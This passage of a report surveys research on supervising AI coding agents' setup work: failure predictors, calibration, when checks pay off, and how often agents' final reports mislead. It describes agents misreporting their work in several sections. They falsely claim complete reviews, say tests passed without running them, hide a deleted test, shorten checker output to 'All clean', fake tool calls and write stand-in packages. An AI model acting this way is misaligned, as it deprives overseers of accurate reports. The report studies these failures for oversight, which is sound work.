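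Failures due to hard issues or weak models therefore remained predictable, but not those due to unlucky attempts. In a smaller data set where two older Llama models attempted each issue at least four times, differences between attempts by the same model at the same issue accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that same-task AUROC for predicting failure rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty in runs by three Llama models, but stayed at about 0.50 for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B. Across 17 other models, the weakest agent's failures were fairly predictable (0.83) and those of the two strongest weren't predictable at all. In one simulation with recorded runs, early stopping solved more tasks on the same budget only once same-task AUROC reached 0.84 to 0.93. Knowing which tasks were hard was far more useful. With a budget of two million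 tokens, choosing tasks by token use and another model's success on them solved 162 tasks, against 53 for trying them in turn.

These results seem to clash with FailFast, a small monitor that does save money. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained it on final outcomes, the number of required tests the code passed along the way, and pairs of good and bad runs on the same issue. It reads the issue and the last eight steps, and raises no alarm in the first 20 steps. It saved 15% to 20% of the tokens when set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded.

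The conflict is smaller than it looks, because stopping a run on a hopeless issue saves tokens even if the monitor recognised only the issue. Restarting from scratch helps only if the first attempt was unlucky. With a more sensitive setting, fresh starts raised the success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%, which Shi and Assunção take as support for their view. But that setting also interrupts about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, which may have offset some real gains. Letting the new attempt use or discard the old one's edits raised the rate to 71.8%.

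*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) looks up similar past runs and their outcomes instead of training a monitor. On SWE-bench Verified, its AUROC for finished runs was 0.78 to 0.85, depending on the model. Similar past runs indicate how difficult a task is, so this result could have the same weakness.

### Carrying doubt from step to step

During a long run, an agent can make a mistake at one uncertain step and then build on it confidently. Uncertainty propagation scores the uncertainty of each step and carries it forward to later steps. In *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*, Almeida, Dasari and colleagues compute the scores from signals available through a model's API and weight them by the type of action. When uncertainty is high, the agent retries the step.

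Replacing uncertain steps raised the success rate on coding tasks by up to 15.6 percentage points with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, but made runs 1.2 to 3 times as long. Average uncertainty also fell by 6% to 20%. This is weak evidence of better work, because replacing uncertain steps would lower the average even if no patch improved. The method should be compared with retrying the same number of randomly chosen steps.

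Retrying can lower accuracy when the uncertainty score is poor. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the previous study, small models rewrote whole programs that a probe had marked as uncertain. Accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points in five of six configurations because the rewrites often replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Rewriting until the tests passed raised accuracy by 6 to 26 points. That comparison favours testing, because the same tests seem to have determined both when rewriting stopped and the final score.

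An agent that judges its uncertainty one step at a time during an install can miss the step that causes a failure. In the DataHub setup, the agent may have had no doubts about installing Node 17, which broke a command seven steps later. Retrying that later command wouldn't have fixed the problem.

In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) look for missing evidence in an agent's run. After the run, a language model splits the claim "the agent completed its task" into smaller claims and links each one to steps that support it, undermine it or leave it unverified. It then estimates the probability of each claim and multiplies the results, so four claims at 90% each give about 66%. In one example, an agent gives up on a project's tests because a dependency won't install, which leaves the claim that its fix works partly unverified.

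In tests on code fixes, office workflows and other long tasks, King and colleagues got better-calibrated estimates by multiplying the probabilities of separate claims than by asking a model for one overall number. An estimate cost 4 to 7 cents with the best-performing model. Multiplying assumes that the claims are independent, so the result would be too low if one missing library could make them all false. Unlike the prosecutor and judge in *SetupX*, the method can't run a command to check an unverified claim.

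### Why recalibration can fail on harder repositories

Any method that produces a probability has to estimate how its scores relate to real success rates, and that relation can change from one set of repositories to another. Suppose an agent gives each setup either a 90% or a 70% chance of working. It gives 90% to four fifths of the setups that work and two fifths of those that don't. A developer fits Platt scaling on 100 easy repositories, where 60 setups work, and then uses it on 100 hard ones, where 20 work. The scaling converts 90% to 75%, because 48 of the 64 easy setups given 90% work. In the hard set, only 16 of the 48 setups given 90% work, or about 33%.

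| Agent's forecast | After Platt scaling | Worked, easy repositories | Worked, hard repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 48 of 64 (75%) | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| 70% | 33% | 12 of 36 (33%) | 4 of 52 (8%) |

The corrected forecasts are perfectly calibrated on the easy repositories. On the hard ones, they average 53%, but only 20% of setups work, and two-thirds of setups with a 75% forecast fail. The agent ranks setups equally well on both sets, with an AUROC of 0.70.

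A developer who knows the new success rate can easily adjust the forecasts. The odds of success fell from 60:40 to 20:80, a factor of six. Dividing the odds in each corrected forecast by six turns 75% into 33% and 33% into 8%, which are exactly the observed rates. This works because working setups get the same mix of forecasts on both sets, and so do broken setups. If broken setups on hard repositories looked more convincing, for instance because more of them failed silently, the adjusted forecasts would still be too high.

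A predictor's estimates can also become less reliable when it is applied to a new agent. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, trained a predictor on runs by nine models, applied Platt scaling and tested it on a tenth. When the tenth was GPT-5-mini, the predictor gave 235 runs at least a 95% chance of success, but only 78% of them succeeded. Its mean forecast was 19 percentage points too high, and correcting for GPT-5-mini's success rate reduced the gap only to 14 points. Its errors were much smaller for most of the other models. FailFast worked on three models that weren't in its training data, after the researchers reset its alarm threshold for each. Zhang and colleagues also report that a calibrator trained on several benchmarks was well calibrated on a new one.

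A predictor can seem well calibrated on new repositories and still be unable to tell successes from failures. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) tested a success predictor on 12 repositories, each time leaving one out of the training data. Its ECE was very low, at 0.015, but its AUROC was 0.481, no better than guessing. About 94% of the outcomes were successes, so almost any constant high forecast would have looked calibrated.

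Most of the evidence on moving from easy to hard material comes from outside coding. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a confidence threshold set on easy questions gave a 23% error rate on hard ones, well above its intended limit. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) transferred corrections between sets of maths and general-knowledge questions. A method that also used unlabelled questions from the new set had lower average error than Platt scaling in all six comparisons.

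Broken builds can add to calibration error in code. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) found three to four times as much calibration error on repositories as on isolated functions, partly because patches that failed to build counted as insecure regardless of the model's confidence.

### Access to weights and tests on installs

Only the first two methods require access to the model itself. A company that sells a closed model could apply either one and show customers the resulting number, but customers couldn't apply either method themselves.

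| Method | Access needed | Past outcomes needed | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | Internal activations, in practice the weights | Yes | Bash, SQL and Python tasks |
| Rewarded confidence | Weights, for training only | Yes, during training | Text games and a simulated shop |
| Failure prediction from records | Text of the run | Yes | Mainly code fixes |
| Step-level uncertainty | Signals from the programming interface | Not for the scores themselves | Code fixes |
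| Confidence Reasoning Graphs | Text of the run | No | Code fixes, office workflows and other long tasks |

None of these studies reports a separate result for installs. For methods that use activations, the Bash tasks are the closest to installs. Cao also tested the run-record predictor on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that includes some installs, but the test was inconclusive. For GPT-5-mini, the predictor's confidence was never high enough to forecast a success.

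Failed installs leave traces that a monitor could use. *Terminal Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to build OpenCV and install the package pymagsac. The agent's environment commands returned a non-zero exit code 38.5% of the time, and it made no checks in the last part of the run. The final test couldn't find the package. But *DeployBench* showed that failed commands are also common in successful setups, so anyone building a monitor would have to show that such traces distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

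A first test of whether a monitor can recognise a failing install, or only a difficult project, may be possible with existing runs. In Li and colleagues' three rounds of HerAgent on SetupBench, at least 12 of the 54 projects worked in some runs and failed in others, so the test could compare successful and failed runs of the same project.

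## What supervisors can take from an agent's estimates and reports

Suppose an agent finishes an install and puts the chance that it works at 97%. Its supervisor can accept the setup or check it first. Let $p$ be the true chance that the setup works, $c$ the cost of a check, and $L$ the extra cost of a failure that nobody notices until later. If the check catches every failure, it is worth doing when

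$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

Suppose a check costs $c$ and an unnoticed failure costs $20c$. The supervisor should then check whenever $p$, the probability that the setup works, is below 95%. If the agent states 97% and that estimate is accurate, the supervisor should skip the check, because skipping costs only 0.03 × 20c = 0.6c on average. But if setups that the agent rates at 97% work only 55% of the time, skipping costs 0.45 × 20c = 9c on average. An error that large is possible, since SUCCESS reports on *DeployBench* were right at most about half the time.

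A check that catches fewer failures has to use fewer resources to be worthwhile. If it catches only half of all failures, the left side of the formula halves, and the threshold in this example falls from 95% to 90%.

Supervisors also decide how long to check. Suppose that after $s$ minutes of checking, a share $e^{-\alpha s}$ of failures is still hidden. If a setup fails with probability $q$ and a minute of checking costs $w$, the total expected cost is $ws + qLe^{-\alpha s}$, which is lowest at

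$$s^{*} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{\alpha q L}{w}$$

Suppose avoiding a hidden failure is worth 200 minutes of checking, and $\alpha = 0.1$. A supervisor should then spend 22 minutes checking a setup with a 45% chance of failure, 11 minutes at 15%, and no time at 5% or less. In the first two cases, 5% of all setups still have failures that nobody notices. A more reliable agent therefore saves time between these two cases but doesn't reduce the number of hidden failures, while a faster way of checking (a higher $\alpha$) does. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), on measuring the time that AI saves, makes the same predictions for people who know the error rate. It also predicts that too much trust makes work faster but worse. In the example, a supervisor who believes that 15% of setups fail when 45% do would check for 11 minutes instead of 22 and miss three times as many failures.

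### Errors over several steps

Small errors in a per-step estimate grow when a setup has many steps. If each of five independent steps works 97% of the time, the whole setup works 86% of the time. At 85% per step, it works only 44% of the time. A supervisor who believes the 97% when the true rate is 85% will expect the setup to work, though it fails more than half the time.

The same error affects where supervisors put checks. Suppose each of the five steps takes ten minutes, a check always finds a failure, and a failed step can simply be run again. If each step succeeds 85% of the time and the supervisor checks only at the end, repeating everything after a failure, the work takes 113 minutes on average. Checking after every step cuts that to 59 minutes but requires about 3.6 more checks, so it saves time overall if a check takes less than about 15 minutes. At a 97% success rate per step,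 a check would have to take less than two minutes to save time. An agent that overstates its reliability can therefore lead a supervisor to skip checks that would save a lot of time.

### How often final reports mislead

Most agents give no probability. The supervisor gets a final message describing the work, which may be the only part of the run anyone reads. The following studies show how such messages can mislead, though none looked specifically at installs.

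*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, which asks agents to review sets of files. Its five tasks include a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. The researchers checked the record of each run and counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs across twelve models.

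In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent's final response misled the user. The agent falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of them and did not mention the gap in 27.5%. The prompts had asked agents to explain the scope of their review, so brevity is a poor excuse for the omission. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% in runs that covered every file.

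*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much lower figure from ordinary use. The study examined about 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions, and the rest from Transluce's own work. A language model checked the sessions for severe overselling, meaning a misleading account of success that was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one session, an agent said it had converted the integration tests, although it had deleted one that it couldn't convert.

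The rate was 1.8% in the public sessions and 0.1% in Transluce's own sessions, or about 1% overall. The rate of around 2% in Transluce's summary applies only to the public sessions.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) also sampled reports from SWE-chat, but they counted any claim that the record contradicted or didn't support. That counting rule helps explain the difference from OverclaimBench.

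| Study | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | An incomplete file review with a false claim or an undisclosed gap | 55% of 1,140 runs |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37% of 435 reports |
| Zhang, public sessions | Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 sessions |
| Zhang, Transluce's sessions | Severe overselling | 0.1% of 3,627 sessions |

The 80.4% covers only incomplete runs, so the table gives the share of all runs, 55%. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from different definitions of "misleading". Within the same public collection, the rate is 37% for any unsupported claim and 1.8% for severe overselling. The 37% includes fairly harmless errors, such as an agent reporting 14 pending to-do items when there were 10.

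The tasks also differ. Smyth and colleagues designed long reviews with evidence spread over many files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying their rates to all agent work. On small coding tasks, *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) found that agents rarely took a shortcut and then reported the job as done, and most of the 14 configurations never did so in 12 runs. A supervisor should therefore expect more misleading reports after a long, tedious setup than after a single install command.

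### What summaries leave out

Even an accurate report covers little of an agent's work. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared final reports with the recorded actions in SWE-chat, which has 5,851 sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the session's actions. A language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

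A summary has to leave things out, so these figures aren't error rates. But a supervisor can't judge from a report's level of detail whether something went wrong, because reports on sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than other reports did. In some reports, the agent also claimed results that no recorded action could have established. In one, it said that all tests passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them.

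In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reader can learn from different records of the same run. They wrote 4,799 questions about failures, decisions and remaining risks in 37 coding tasks.

| Source of the answers | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |
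| The agent itself, asked directly | 93.6% |

The gap remained when the agent's fix was correct. At the end of 30 successful repairs, the reports alone were enough to answer 57% of the questions, compared with 92% for the full record. When a report wasn't enough to answer a question, it often mentioned the subject, but too vaguely to be useful.

The agents usually gave the right answer when asked. After an install, a supervisor could ask which commands failed, which packages the agent replaced, and which parts of the program it never ran. This takes very little effort, but it works only for problems the supervisor thinks to ask about. The questions in the study came from the full record, which a supervisor relying on reports hasn't read.

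### Admitted failures in newer models

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for newer models, although its tasks involved controlling a simulated robot. Agents wrote programs to make the robot do things such as stack blocks or open a microwave. They could end an attempt by stating whether they had succeeded, and a hidden test then checked the result. The table covers 75 attempts by each agent.

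| Agent | Failed attempts | Failure admitted | Success claimed | No claim | Success claims that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI | 20 | 14 | 3 | 3 | 54 of 57 (95%) |
| Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's harness | 38 | 14 | 13 | 11 | 36 of 49 (73%) |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 41 | 12 | 11 | 18 | 30 of 41 (73%) |

GPT-6 Astra reported 70% of its failures, and Claude Opus 5 reported 37% or 29%, depending on the harness. Every attempt that ended without a report of success or failure had hit a limit on time or tool calls, so the agent had no chance to give one. Among failed attempts that did end with a report, GPT-6 Astra reported failure in 82% and Claude Opus 5 in 52% with either harness.

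GPT-6 Astra's success claims were right about 95% of the time, which is the threshold in the illustrative example. But with only 57 claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 98%. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of the models from those of their harnesses, and it doesn't show whether models are becoming more honest over time.

### Building on an unnoticed mistake

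A false report does more damage when the agent's next task depends on the faulty work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* measured this with 280 chains of 20 coding requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request began in a fresh conversation, with the code left from the previous request. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agent never saw the results.

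Ten models completed an average of 95% of requests when they started from code that was known to work. When they worked through a whole chain of requests on their own, they ended with fully working code only 51% of the time. Compounding explains much of this drop, since an agent with a 95% chance of success on each of 20 independent requests has a 36% chance of completing them all. The agents completed about 40% of chains without any mistakes. The 51% also includes chains where the agent broke something and later repaired it.

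Earlier mistakes made later requests harder, so the steps were not independent. Averaged over the ten models, the success rate on the next request fell as the number of earlier failures rose.

| Earlier requests still failing | Success rate for the next request |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| One | 88% |
| Two | 82% |
| Three or more | 74% |

Part of this decline is because the requests that follow a failure tend to be harder. But the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when agents started from the developers' code. Agents' earlier work was nearly as good a starting point if it had passed the hidden tests, with a difference of less than four percentage points for every model.

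Agents were also poor at finding these mistakes by reading code. They were right 53% of the time when asked whether a finished piece of work was correct. Some approved almost everything, while the stricter ones rejected about half of the correct work. A second agent that only reads the first agent's work is therefore a poor substitute for running a test.

Telling the agent that verification had failed helped more. When researchers did this after each failed request and let the agent try one repair, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. Naming the failing test was more effective. For two models, naming it once worked about as well as three rounds of saying only that something was wrong.

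These corrections added 47 to 294 model calls per chain and raised the share of chains in which the agent broke a working test by 3 to 9 points. A few false alarms did little harm. When the researchers wrongly rejected one in ten correct pieces of work, chain completion fell by at most two points.

The projects came with their dependencies already installed, so the agents in this test didn't have to set up environments. But setups can fail in a similar way, as in the DataHub case, where an early install broke a later command.

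### Rebuilding and running the setup

The best way to catch a setup that works only by accident is to rebuild it from its written instructions in a clean environment. Such a setup may depend on a repair that the instructions leave out, as happened when Li and colleagues stopped HerAgent from saving its repairs in the setup script. Yang and colleagues describe a related mistake, where an agent called a production service "deployed and healthy" when the health check had tested an older version. A clean rebuild makes it much clearer which version was tested.

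A rebuild repeats every download and compilation, which for a machine-learning project can take another ten minutes and many gigabytes. It can also fail through no fault of the agent, because a server is down or a package has changed since the first attempt. A clean container on the same machine still uses that machine's graphics driver, so it won't reveal a driver problem on someone else's machine.

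The supervisor should then run the program that the user needs, with a small input. A short run like this exposed the missing package in the AdaLoRA setup on *DeployBench*. A substitute test can mislead even if it passes. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent tested a plugin with a mock version of its host application. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent said it should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it in the real application.

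Running the program takes more preparation than importing a package. Someone has to choose a command, a small input and an expected result, and the program may need a paid service or scarce hardware. A program that sends messages or changes a database also needs a safe place to run. If the run fails, the supervisor should give the agent the command and the error, since the agents in *BOBA* repaired more when they knew which test had failed.

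### Keeping logs and accepting bad news

A supervisor should keep the full output of every command, because agents often shorten it. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to one line, showing that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. Piping an install command to `tail` can hide a failure in the same way.

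*Agentic process evidence* (2026) recommends recording the prompts, the agent's replies, and every tool call with its arguments and result. The harness should write this record, since an agent may be able to alter a record it controls. Smyth and colleagues cite the evaluation organisation METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident and found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

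Reading an agent's logs takes much more effort than storing them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who read detailed records of agents' steps missed small but important errors. A better display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. Logs can also contain passwords and access keys, which somebody has to protect or remove.

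Software can help supervisors check reports. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares each claim in a report with the record of the run. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found only 60% when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had less success with an older, smaller model, which classified 67% of a sample of claims as supported, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. A supervisor should test an automated checker against some hand-checked reports before relying on it.

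When an agent reports failure, the supervisor should usually believe it. In Lyu and colleagues' test, 40 of the three agents' 42 failure claims were right. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found a similar pattern in ten agents working on command-line tasks. When an agent's own check indicated an error, there was one about 93% of the time, but many faulty solutions passed their agent's checks.

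Supervisors who accept a reported failure also avoid pressuring the agent to fake a success. An agent that reports it can't obtain a package, and is told to keep trying, may write a stand-in for it. Tools for stopping and reporting help only if the supervisor respects the report. However, some setups the agent gives up on are possible, as on SILT, where GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded and GPT-5.4-Mini did not. It therefore makes sense to treat the report as true of that attempt, read the stated obstacle, and decide whether to supply what is missing or try a stronger agent.

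### Keeping a record of an agent's accuracy

The checking formula needs the share of an agent's success claims that turn out to be right, and the supervisor can measure this by checking setups and recording the results. It takes a fairly long record to justify skipping checks. If 5% of an agent's approved setups were broken, the chance of finding no failure in $n$ checks would be

$$0.95^{n}$$

If each setup independently has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that $n$ in a row succeed is $0.95^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n = 59$. A supervisor who wants reasonable evidence that fewer than one in twenty setups fail therefore needs 59 successful checks in a row. When less is at stake, evidence that fewer than one in five fail may be enough, and that takes 14 successful checks in a row.

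The record should separate different kinds of work. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns AI in regulated firms, tested one model that was 93% accurate overall but only 32% accurate at reconciling accounts. An agent could likewise be reliable with ordinary Python packages but unreliable with compiled extensions or graphics cards. Splitting the record leaves fewer cases in each group, so the estimates take longer to become useful.

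If the agent states probabilities, the supervisor can use past cases to choose a probability of success above which to skip checks, then test that threshold on different cases. The supervisor should still check a random sample of high-confidence setups to find out how often they fail. The supervisor should also run new checks when the model or harness changes or the projects get harder, since the old success rate may no longer apply.

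### Steps that need no check

Supervisors can't check everything, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that people's capacity for review doesn't grow just because agents produce more work. Under the checking formula, supervisors also have good reason to trust agents on many steps, even if the agents are overconfident, because $L$ is small when a mistake is easy to notice and undo.

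In Yang and colleagues' data, sorting out a misleading report took an average of 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time after a user challenged it. As a rough example, if an unnoticed mistake takes about 13 minutes to sort out and a check takes five, the check is worthwhile only when the agent's chance of success is below 62%. A supervisor would therefore do better to let an agent carry on if it succeeds 70% of the time, even if it is badly overconfident and claims 97%. The 13 minutes leaves out most of the user's own time and any harm done before the user noticed the mistake, so the real threshold would often be higher.

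Most agent actions may be easy to undo. Of the 355,942 actions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 0.3% matched patterns for commands that are hard to undo, such as forced pushes and recursive deletions. A list of patterns will miss some dangerous commands, though, and even a few can do more damage than thousands of failed installs.

Whether an install can be undone depends on where it happens. In a disposable container with a saved snapshot, the supervisor can discard a bad package and start again. On a shared machine, the same command may replace a package version that another program needs. Discarding the container doesn't help if a malicious package has already copied an access key, so an agent working without checks shouldn't have valuable credentials. A step that is easy to undo can also become hard to undo once other work depends on it, so the best time to check is just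 before the next stage begins.
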